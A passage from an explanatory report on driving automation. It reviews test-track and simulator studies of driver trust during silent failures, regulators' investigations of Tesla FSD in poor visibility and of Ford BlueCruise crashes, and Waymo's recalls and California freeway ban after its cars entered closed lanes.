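The participants were 106 Volvo employees whose jobs didn't involve developing automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h on a track near Gothenburg. After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. Drivers could briefly see the obstacle from a bend beforehand, but the lead car then hid it until they were about three seconds, or 60 m, away.

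In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only brief instructions to supervise, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. Only one driver steered before the braking began. Eleven had looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep.

In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. Sixteen drivers read a two-page manual on their duty to supervise and the system's limitations. Another 60 took a half-hour class, in most cases between a day and two weeks before the drive. They were told that the car doesn't detect objects on the road, and they watched a video of a driver having to brake or steer around one. All 76 drivers received reminders if they looked away too long, and half of those who took the class also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

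| Preparation | Obstacle | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Class | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Class, hands on the wheel | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class, hands on the wheel | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |

In total, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle, and the differences between conditions were not statistically significant. The reminders did improve attention. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the obstacle, drivers looked at the road 93% of the time on average, compared with 76% in the first experiment.

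Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers who crashed saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. In effect, half an hour of smooth driving had influenced these drivers more than half an hour of instruction. One driver had been about to steer around the bag but held back, believing the car would do it. Others said they trusted the car because it had held its lane and distance so steadily.

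There had been no obstacles in the lane, so the smooth driving was not evidence of how the automated system would handle them.

The 16 drivers who read the manual had seen the car fail halfway through the drive, when it drifted into the next lane. Six of them did nothing, and the car steered itself back after 8 to 18 seconds. Victor and colleagues suggest that one kind of failure may not prepare drivers for another, or that trust recovers within 15 minutes. Another possibility is that the drivers who waited learned that the car would correct itself. Drivers could learn the same thing from a car that drifts when leaves cover the lane markings and straightens up when the paint reappears.

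### How well the expectation account holds up

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) went through the video of the same 76 drivers and timed their reactions in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, a closer analysis rather than an independent replication. After the event, the drivers had rated how far they trusted the car to handle it, from 1 to 7. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed.

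The timing supports the expectation account. Drivers with high and low trust first showed surprise at about the same time, between seven and eight seconds before the obstacle. But the median driver with low trust began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the median driver with high trust only 1.1 seconds before. At 70 km/h, those drivers were 37 m and 21 m from the obstacle when they began to steer. About a third of those who crashed never touched the wheel during the event.

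Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not significantly change when they showed surprise or steered. A driver can be looking at the obstacle with their hands on the wheel and still be waiting for the car to respond.

Expectation may not fully explain the crashes, though. Pipkorn and colleagues cite Tivesten and colleagues (2019), who found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. In the experiment with the class, 38% of those who crashed glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't. Nearly everyone was watching the road in the last two seconds, but some may have understood less of what was happening when the lead car swerved.

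The trust ratings are also hard to interpret because drivers gave them afterwards. A driver who has just hit an inflatable car may report high trust to explain the crash, or give a lower rating out of disappointment. Of the 46 high-trust drivers, 25 still avoided the obstacle.

The setting also differed from ordinary driving, because drivers shared the car with a test leader and a safety driver, and the lead car was the only other traffic. Two of the five who hit the bag after reading the manual said they had decided not to intervene, and some said that hitting the target in a controlled test was probably not dangerous. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than other people do. The 28% is therefore a poor estimate of how many drivers would hit a real obstacle on a real road.

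The experiments can't show that instruction is useless, because every driver who faced the obstacle without automatic braking had received some. Nobody knows how many uninstructed drivers would have crashed. The only comparison is between the manual group, where 31% crashed, and the class group, where 27% did. The manual group had just 16 people, so the 95% confidence interval for its crash rate runs from about 14% to 56%. The class could therefore have helped much more than the manual, or no more at all.

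The results show that a clear explanation is not enough for everyone. A driver may know the limit in advance and recognize the situation, yet still predict the wrong thing in the moment. Victor and colleagues suggest that engineers either design automation that doesn't rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge and has to act.

Other experiments only partly support this finding. Pipkorn and colleagues cite Körber and colleagues (2018), who also found more collisions among people with high trust. But Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, tested 26 users and non-users of the system and found that users' mental models influenced their reaction to a failure, while trust did not. The disagreement may be partly about terminology. The drivers in Volvo's experiment rated their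 trust in the car to handle one particular event, which is close to saying what they thought it would do, and such expectations are part of a mental model.

The finding about hands on the wheel may not apply to other failures. In Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017), drivers who ignored reminders to look at the road had to put their hands on the wheel, which led to more successful responses when the car drifted out of its lane without an alert. This result is probably the better guide to what happens when a car loses its lane on leaves, because that car also drifts. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver who is holding the wheel may counter-steer by reflex if the car suddenly steers the wrong way. A reflex doesn't depend on what the driver expects, but a stationary bag wouldn't trigger this one because it doesn't cause a pull on the wheel.

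### Later reactions to silent failures

The delay also appears in experiments where the driver faces a braking vehicle rather than a puzzling obstacle. Pipkorn and colleagues describe a 2019 study, also by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, in which the vehicle ahead braked and adaptive cruise control failed to respond, without warning the driver. Drivers using adaptive cruise control braked later than those using ordinary cruise control, which only holds a set speed.

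The proposed explanation involves *looming*, the growth of an object's image as it approaches. An object of width w at distance d, closing at speed v, grows at a rate of about

w × v / d²

radians per second. People with ordinary cruise control brake once the growth exceeds what they expect. People with adaptive cruise control expect the car to brake, so they tolerate more growth before they act. If they wait for twice as much, the remaining distance when they react is 1/√2, or 71%, of what it would have been. A driver who would normally react to a stationary obstacle at 60 m would react at 42 m instead, and at 70 km/h that is 0.9 seconds later.

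If expectation works in this way, drivers can lose time without being distracted or asleep. A 2026 simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, is consistent with this. In three events where a hazard developed, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later with partial automation than when driving manually, and they had less time left before a collision. Most of those driving manually acted before the hazard fully developed. Automation had no consistent effect on when drivers first looked at the hazards. One comparison showed a difference, but according to the paper it may be a fluke.

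*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an experiment by Louw and colleagues on silent failures of lane keeping, drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly and left their lane more often. A driver whose car follows the wrong line over leaves could be both unaware of the limit and distracted, since someone who expects the car to handle the leaves has more reason to pick up a phone.

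Wang and colleagues exposed 48 drivers to six silent failures each, in daylight or at night. Three involved a visible hazard, such as roadworks, and three involved one that was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. Some participants saw a windscreen display of what the car had detected, what it planned to do, or both. The displays improved takeovers by improving drivers' awareness of the situation. Showing what the car had detected improved awareness most, while showing its planned path increased trust most.

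This was a different kind of knowledge from anything in a manual or class. A pedestrian with no box drawn around them on the display is immediate evidence that the car has reached a limit, so the driver doesn't have to remember a warning and work out whether it applies.

### Simulated Level 3 and Level 4 cars

At higher levels of automation, drivers may have less to do, but they still need to know when to act. In the 2023 conference paper *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*, Manser, Campbell and colleagues studied 48 people with no experience of Level 2 or Level 3 systems. Each took four simulated drives of about 15 minutes, two with a Level 3 system and two with a Level 4 system that also allowed manual driving.

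Several of the situations resembled a leafy road. In one, dirt partly covered the lane markings on a bend. The Level 3 car became unsteady in its lane, while the Level 4 car steered normally. In another, old lane markings were visible beside the new ones. For half of the participants, a dashboard icon turned yellow and flashed, and two beeps sounded, when the system had trouble detecting something; for the other half, the icon stayed green.

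The messages did not measurably change how well people understood the systems or how much they trusted them. A training video at the start raised the average score on a test of understanding from 43.5% to 60.7%.

Telling people about limits may still work. The yellow icon indicated that something was wrong, but not that dirt had hidden the paint. The messages mostly required no action, and in the Level 4 car nothing visibly went wrong afterwards. Beggiato and Krems's participants had read a description of the problems before they drove, so they could connect what they saw with what they had read.

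After their second drive with each system, people scored 74% on questions about the Level 4 system and 58% on questions about the Level 3 system. Manser and colleagues associate better understanding with the steadier Level 4 car. But the Level 4 questions may have been easier. Someone who assumes that a car handles everything will usually choose the right answer if the car handles nearly everything, but will often be wrong about a Level 3 car.

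Trust in the Level 3 system fell by 0.22 points on a seven-point scale between the two drives, while trust in the Level 4 system did not fall. But the second Level 3 drive was the only one in which the car failed outright. It went straight on at a bend with dirty markings until the driver took over. That failure could explain the whole drop, even if drivers were not gradually learning about the system.

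### What half an hour in a simulator leaves out

Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, so participants have less reason to intervene than they would on a road. They also know that a study will probably include an incident, which may make them more alert than usual. The experiments alone cannot show which effect is stronger. The artificial setting distorts comparisons between groups less than overall crash rates, because everyone in a study faces it.

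Failures also come far more often in these experiments than in real driving. Wang and colleagues' participants met six in one session, so by the last they had good reason to expect another. A driver whose car fails once a year meets each failure after months without one. Victor and colleagues came closer to this with 30 minutes of nearly faultless driving. Trust built up in that time, which suggests that a year of such driving could do more harm. But longer experience might also improve drivers' knowledge, as it did for some of the new owners in the AAA study.

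Most of the experiments also give the driver something to react to, such as a motorcycle, a bag or a braking vehicle. Leaves covering lane lines pose no visible threat, so the driver has to notice the problem without such a cue. Manser and colleagues came closest to testing this situation when they used dirty lane markings, but the published results cover questionnaires, not how quickly people took over.

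None of these studies followed drivers for a full year. To test seasonal knowledge, researchers would have to teach drivers about leaves one autumn, let them drive on clear roads through winter, spring and summer, and record what they do on the first leaf-covered bend of the next autumn.

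## Crash investigations where a driver was supervising

Experimenters can't safely stage a failure on a public road for a driver who has no reason to expect one that day, but crash investigators can study such failures. In the United States, two federal agencies do most of this work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and can seek a recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines probable causes and makes nonbinding recommendations.

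NHTSA and the NTSB reached different conclusions about an early death in a car with partial automation. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under a truck crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Neither the driver nor the car braked. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. Later that year, the NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for relying too much on the automation. It also blamed Autopilot's design, which let the driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system on roads it wasn't meant for.

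### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is partial automation despite its name, and it navigates using only cameras. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into four FSD crashes in poor visibility. Electrek reports that in one of them the car killed a pedestrian.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which it must carry out before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. By then NHTSA had found nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the number of vehicles covered had grown from 2.4 million to 3.2 million. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that opened the analysis, lists six more incidents for review.

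In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of them, including those on individual crashes and on alerts to drivers. As of early December, the investigation appears to still be open, with no recall.

NHTSA suspects that FSD fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance, and fails to warn the driver properly. Tesla could fix this alleged defect without making FSD any better at driving in fog, as long as the car detected the problem and handed control to the driver in time.

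### Detecting that the cameras can't see

*Degradation detection* is a system's check on whether its own sensors still work well enough for it to drive. It has three steps:

1. The software detects that the camera images have become too poor, for example because low sun is shining into the lens.
2. It either keeps driving or hands control back to the driver, perhaps slowing the car as well.
3. It alerts the driver early enough for them to look up, understand the problem and act.

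In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asks how long each step takes and which kinds of poor visibility the software can't recognise at all.

The software's delays and the driver's add up. In an invented example, a car at 100 km/h meets glare 222 m, or eight seconds, before a stationary vehicle. The software takes three seconds to detect the glare and one more to choose a response and sound an alert, and the driver takes two seconds to react. The car covers 167 m in those six seconds. The remaining 55 m is just enough to stop on dry asphalt, where braking takes about 53 m. If detection takes one second longer, the driver has only 28 m to brake and hits the vehicle at almost 70 km/h.

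In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA found more crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

These two failures probably have a common cause. If the software uses the same images to find other vehicles and to judge visibility, a single patch of glare can interfere with both. A second type of sensor could help, because a radar echo from a vehicle that doesn't appear in the images suggests a problem with the images. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced degradation detection as part of that change. NHTSA has asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of using cameras alone.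 The agency doesn't describe the contents, and the title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

A more sensitive detector also raises more false alarms. Suppose (again with invented figures) that visibility is dangerously poor in 100 of every 100,000 minutes of driving. A detector that catches 95% of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others gives 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones. Drivers would soon learn to ignore it. A stricter setting might cut the false alarms to 100 but miss 30 of the dangerous minutes instead of 5. NHTSA has asked Tesla what it changed to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether the software missed more real cases as a result.

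This kind of check would probably miss leaves on the road. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility covers light sources and airborne obscurants that the car can't clear the way its wipers clear rain. A camera can take a sharp picture of a road covered in leaves, so the software would have to check whether it can find the lane as well as whether the image is clear.

### Tesla's updates

Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day.

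Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. By that analysis, the update could have prevented at most three crashes, and only if the drivers had responded to the earlier alerts. NHTSA's concern covers the updated version as well as the original.

In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Drivers may not know either, and two people driving the same model could get different warnings in the same fog.

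In 2024, Tesla also changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, which may have made the warning easier to miss. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. There could be a good reason, such as frequent false alarms, but a driver who isn't looking at the screen needs the warning most and would not notice a silent yellow message.

Tesla also says it has largely overcome one of the underlying problems, the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA cites an April 2025 earnings call in which the company described a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates this degradation. The name suggests that the software uses raw light readings from the camera sensor instead of a processed picture. This could plausibly help, because ordinary processing can turn a very bright area into featureless white even when the sensor recorded some detail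 there.

Fog and dust are harder to correct for because they scatter or block light before it reaches the camera, and processing cannot fully recover the missing information. NHTSA has asked Tesla for test results, a list of the cars that have the feature, and an assessment of whether it would have improved detection in each crash. Until independent results are available, drivers have little reason to assume that the feature makes FSD safe in fog.

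### Whose error it was

Tesla's case rests on the driver's duty to supervise. In a footnote on its website, Tesla states that FSD needs active supervision and does "not make the vehicle autonomous". It also publishes a list of conditions that can impair the system. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators accuse Tesla of misleading safety claims but acknowledge that it still tells drivers to supervise.

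This argument is stronger for fog than for many other limits, because a driver who is watching the road can see fog and slow down without an alert. Alerts can also do harm if drivers start to assume that they are safe whenever there is no alert. On this view, operator lapses caused most of the nine crashes.

NHTSA believes the drivers "may have been unaware" that their cars had met conditions FSD couldn't handle, or that it was up to them to intervene. It infers this from the circumstances of the crashes, and the letter cites no interviews with the drivers.

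The two kinds of unawareness need different remedies. A driver can see fog without knowing how much of it the cameras can handle, and a timely alert would fix that. A driver who thinks the car is responsible for avoiding a collision has misunderstood their own role, and might wait for the car to act even after an alert.

NHTSA has also asked Tesla to justify 15 public statements about FSD. In one, Tesla posted that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. When asked whether a driver could text while using the system, Musk said yes, depending on the surrounding traffic.

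These statements badly weaken the argument that Tesla has told drivers what they need to know. An owner who reads both the footnote and the social media posts has to decide which to believe, and the posts are more prominent. But the posts can't explain every crash, because all 14 on NHTSA's list date from October 2024 or later, after the fatal crash of November 2023.

Tesla and the regulator could both be right. A driver who looks away in fog has made an error, but the car may still have a defect if it gives no warning until just before impact. They disagree about who has to change something. If the crashes were only operator lapses, the remedy is better training or closer monitoring of drivers. If degradation detection is defective, Tesla may have to fix it in millions of cars.

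Telling drivers to supervise makes it their duty, but it doesn't ensure that they will do it, as the collisions in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments showed. A manufacturer that expects some drivers to fail to supervise has good reason to design for that failure, whoever is legally responsible.

NHTSA has asked Tesla how well customers' understanding of FSD's limits in poor visibility matches the actual limits, and has requested any research on the question. If Tesla has measured this, its data would show what drivers know far more directly than inferences from nine crashes can.

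### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

The NTSB's completed investigation, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), covers two crashes of 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel.

On 24 February 2024, a Mach-E on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit stationary vehicles on a motorway in Philadelphia, and two people died. Collision Repair Mag reports that investigators found no braking or steering by the driver or the car before either impact.

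The NTSB named driver failure as the probable cause of the San Antonio crash, and found that overreliance on the automation contributed to both that crash and the one in Philadelphia. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence. Ford's defence resembles Tesla's. According to Newsday, the company says that BlueCruise isn't fully autonomous and that it monitors drivers to make sure they watch the road.

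The NTSB also asked Ford to change BlueCruise to reduce speeding and improve drivers' attention. Its recommendations to federal regulators included performance standards for partial automation and better detection of distracted drivers. As it had after the Williston crash, the board treated a driver's failure as something that a car's design can make more or less likely.

A better check on the cameras might not have prevented either crash. Driver assistance can fail to respond to stationary vehicles when the car is travelling at motorway speed, even if the images are clear, and surveys on adaptive cruise control suggest that many owners don't know this. When a car doesn't respond because it can't classify an obstacle, that failure doesn't trigger a warning about poor visibility, so the driver's attention is the only safeguard left.

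### What the crash records leave out

Investigators can often reconstruct a single crash in detail. For each FSD crash, NHTSA has asked for video, vehicle data, the software version, the alerts during the drive and the time between the last alert and the impact. With those records, the agency can work out which step of degradation detection failed and whether the driver had time to respond.

The public usually gets much less information. US carmakers must report certain crashes if partial automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the software version, its account of what happened, and the field that covers the system's operating area. Without these, outsiders can't tell whether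 the cars were within their operational design domain (ODD) or whether a later update has fixed the problem.

Police reports can omit that driver assistance was engaged. In August 2026, a Tesla crossed the central reservation of a New Jersey highway, hit an oncoming vehicle and killed the other driver. Police said that the Tesla's driver had lost control. But *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla's report to NHTSA listed the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged".

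Electrek reporters find such cases by comparing the time, city and vehicle in Tesla's redacted reports with local news, and checking that no other crash that month fits. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported more matches in November.

A match doesn't show that the automation caused the crash. The driver may have switched it off 20 seconds earlier or been overriding it. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that in a fatal crash into a house in Texas, the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. A reader told only that the system was "engaged" could blame the wrong party.

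The choice of time window also affects the count. The senators' letter notes that Tesla's safety statistics include a crash only if FSD was on in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Suppose FSD drifts towards a ditch, and the driver takes over and crashes eight seconds later. Tesla would have to report the crash to NHTSA if it was serious enough, but could leave it out of its safety statistics. But a long window also includes crashes that happened well after the driver had taken full control.

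Some crashes may be missing from the count. The senators point out that a severe impact can destroy the equipment that sends crash data to Tesla. NHTSA reports that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying FSD crashes consistently, so it may have under-reported them for part of the period.

Even a complete list of crashes wouldn't give a crash rate, because carmakers don't have to report how far their vehicles have driven. NHTSA states that it has not adjusted its crash data for distance or operational design domain. The count of 3.2 million vehicles in the FSD investigation can't replace mileage data, because it covers cars equipped with FSD, and NHTSA has had to ask which of them have an active subscription.

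The estimated crash rate depends heavily on how much of the driving was in poor visibility and how many of the crashes NHTSA found, as some invented figures show. If owners had driven 4 billion km with FSD on, and 1% of that was in poor visibility, nine crashes would mean one per 4.4 million km in those conditions. If only 0.1% was in poor visibility, the rate would be one per 440,000 km. If NHTSA had also found only half of the crashes, it would be one per 220,000 km, twenty times the first rate. To judge whether any of these rates was high, NHTSA would also need to know how often people crash when driving themselves through similar fog and glare.

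NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. That would give the total distance driven, but not the distance driven in fog. NHTSA has also requested counts of correct detections, missed detections and false alarms from the data Tesla used to develop its visibility checks. Unlike the nine crashes, those counts could show how often the software fails to recognise poor visibility, but only in the images Tesla included in its tests.

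## Driverless fleets: when the company has to know the limits

Passengers in a driverless taxi can't take over, so the company that runs the fleet has to know which conditions its cars handle badly and keep the cars out of them. The company has some advantages over a private driver, because it owns every car, records every trip, and can change the software or the list of permitted roads for the whole fleet. Even so, Waymo's cars kept driving into closed freeway lanes in 2026 after the company had identified the problem and released a fix.

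### Deciding where the cars may go

A driverless fleet's operational design domain (ODD) is partly a legal matter. In California, a company needs approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles to deploy driverless cars on public roads, and it must submit a separate application to change the operational parameters. Waymo's first permit for driverless testing in the state allowed its cars to drive at any hour on urban and rural roads and on highways with a 65 mph limit, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018).

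The permitted area can be much larger than the area a company serves. In November 2025, the DMV let Waymo operate throughout the Bay Area, in Sacramento and in nearly all of Southern California, but CBS News Los Angeles' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports that Waymo had announced no timeline for using the new areas. The company decides which permitted roads to open and when. It can also close them by removing a road from the cars' maps, keeping cars off certain roads in heavy rain, or suspending service in a whole city.

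Under California's new rules, local emergency officials can also close an area temporarily by sending companies a "do not enter" zone, Sierra Daily News reports. Cars already inside must leave. Officials who know about a fire or flood can thus inform the fleet, but the zones are for public safety incidents, so companies still need another way to learn about routine roadworks.

A company could use a map of tree-lined streets, the date and the wind forecast to predict where leaves will cover the road, and keep its cars off those streets until crews had swept them. It would first need to know that leaves were a problem, and how much cover was too much. The first car down a street each morning could also record the road's condition for the rest of the fleet, which no private driver can arrange.

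### Thirteen entries in spring

Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in the Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (Walford, 2026). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) also lists Miami and Austin.

Waymo described the first failures in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA on 17 June. The autumn dates come from the company's later recall documents, as reported in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

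| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Began reviewing the events on 20 April, and restricted freeway driving until it had improved awareness of closures and the response to them |
| 18 May | Seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving the next day while it looked for the causes |
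| June | | Decided on a recall on 8 June, updated the software from 16 to 29 June, and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entered closed freeway lanes | Released an update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more entered lanes closed off with cones | Stopped freeway driving in all its markets, and filed another recall on 19 November |

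In April, Waymo learned that its cars could miss a closure sign on a ramp. The roadworks were planned, so a list of closures could in principle have kept the cars away even if they never recognised a sign.

The May entries showed that the April measures were not enough. Waymo said the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, a car could detect the cones correctly and still drive between them.

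Passengers could not correct either error. Wilkins describes a couple in San Francisco whose robotaxi took them onto the freeway in May and sped through a construction zone while police chased it.

### The June fix

Waymo's recall covered 3,871 of its fifth-generation driving systems. A *recall* here means a formal safety notice to the regulator and a remedy, neither of which requires a car to visit a workshop. Because Waymo owned every car, it could tell NHTSA in an amended filing on 2 July that all vehicles capable of driverless operation had the new software. Tesla's supervised cars belong to private owners, and NHTSA has had to ask the company which cars have which update.

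The new software was better at recognising construction zones and gave them higher priority over other hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in a construction zone, and responded better to emergency vehicles in these zones. Outside the software, Waymo improved how it identified planned roadworks and enabled more remote assistance for cars that had already entered a zone.

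These changes address both causes that Waymo had found. But if the software doesn't recognise the cones, nothing prompts the car to slow down or to give the construction zone priority. The list of planned roadworks is the only safeguard that doesn't depend on recognising the cones, and it can't include a closure that nobody has reported to Waymo.

Passenger rides on freeways resumed in late July, Walford reports. By early November, Waymo had recorded eight more entries into closed lanes.

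### Why the fix didn't hold

One likely reason is that "closed lane" covers many different conditions. A human driver knows to stay out on seeing a sign on a ramp, a row of cones with gaps, or a line of patrol cars, but software may need separate training and testing for each. A fix for the layouts seen in April and May might not work on a new one. The November recall describes the cars as "improperly recognizing" closed lanes, so recognition was still at least part of the problem.

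The fleet had also changed. Waymo limited its June recall to fifth-generation systems because only those could use freeways without a driver. The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. If sixth-generation cars had joined the freeway service by autumn, Waymo's tests of the June fix on fifth-generation cars may not have fully applied to them.

The fix may also have partly worked. If it halved entries per kilometre while freeway driving tripled, total entries would still rise by half. Outsiders could check this only if Waymo published its freeway mileage and, ideally, the number of closures its cars passed correctly.

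A summer without problems would have been weak evidence that the fix had worked. The spring entries in the recall report fall on three dates within roughly 26 weeks of the start of passenger service, or about one day with entries every nine weeks. The next entries Waymo listed came about 14 weeks after it returned to freeways. If such days occurred at random at the spring rate, the chance of none in 14 weeks would be about 20%, even without a fix. The true chance was probably higher, since passenger rides didn't resume until a month into that period.

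The calculation counts days because the entries came in groups. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, whereas a human driver who misses a sign is usually followed by others who see it. Three Waymo cars entered the same closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Perhaps they arrived too close together for anyone to intervene, or the company didn't notice the first entry in time to divert the rest. A company can know a limit well in advance and still recognise too late that its cars have reached it.

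Walford dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November, the day before Waymo's last update, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) places them in the following week, which fits the three entries Waymo reported for 9 November. Either way, cars entered closed lanes after the update.

### California's order

On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into active construction zones. He said the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May entries.

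The DMV also cited a car that appeared to try to get past a Highway Patrol traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. Rivers reports that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

Waymo said the construction zone encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets, and later described its recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". In June, it had called its cars' performance around freeway roadworks "an area of improvement", according to SelfDrivingCars360's *Waymo restricts freeway rides after robotaxis enter work zones*.

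Waymo reported 11 entries in the autumn, none of which ended in a collision, but that is too few to show that the risk is low. If each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). The true risk is probably much lower. Road workers on foot are the most exposed to it.

The order is still broad, since it also bans driving on freeways where no lane is closed. Without freeways, Waymo's cars have to take longer routes on local roads, which have their own risks. But a ban limited to closed lanes would have been useless, because the cars' failure to recognise closed lanes was part of the problem. The cars had entered closed lanes again after each of several fixes, so the DMV had good reason to demand evidence before letting them back on freeways.

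Waymo can still collect such evidence. It says it will continue freeway testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). As of 30 November, the company had no final remedy, and its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The California ban will stay in place until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action.

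Another Waymo fix may have failed in a similar way. In December 2025, the company recalled 3,067 systems because its cars had passed stopped school buses. The recall report filed with NHTSA covers software released from 20 August 2025 until an update on 5 November, which suggests a new release had introduced or worsened the fault. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether the fix had worked, since most violations came after it.

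### Flooded roads

Waymo's cars also had trouble with floods. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, but kept going.

Unlike some of the cars that entered the roadworks, this one had recognised the condition, but it responded wrongly. The software needed to stop the car when it detected this kind of water on a faster road, so a better camera would not have helped.

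The same day, without waiting for new software, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. These restrictions depend on the company predicting where floods will occur, not on a car judging the depth of water correctly, and a blocked drain can flood a road that no forecast has marked. NHTSA's letter about the recall listed the final remedy as still under development.

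The restrictions can also cost a company a lot of business. CarScoops' *Waymo’s Self-Driving Brain Can’t Spot A Closed Freeway* reports that Waymo paused service in several cities after its cars repeatedly came upon flooded roads. In Atlanta, one car sat in floodwater for nearly an hour before conditions were good enough for a person to reach it.

Waymo decided on the flood recall four days after a single event, while the freeway recall took 58 days from the first entry in Phoenix. But the date of a recall does not always show when a company acted. Waymo restricted freeway driving within a day of the entries on 19 April and again within a day of those on 18 May. A more important difference is that it lifted the freeway restrictions each time and the cars then failed again.

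### Help from a distance

A company can keep a human available without putting one in the car. In *remote assistance*, a person elsewhere answers a question or suggests a route while the software keeps driving. The assistant might confirm that a lane is closed and approve a way around it. In *remote driving*, the person steers and brakes over a mobile connection.

Remote operators usually work from camera video, often with a map or a display of what the software has detected. They can use common sense that the software lacks, such as working out from the kerb and parked cars where the lane runs on a street covered in leaves. But video compression can blur the edge of the road, and the operator can't feel the tyres slip. If low sun washes out the camera image, the operator can't see the road either. A display that shows two clear lane lines in the wrong place could mislead a remote operator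 just as it could mislead a driver.

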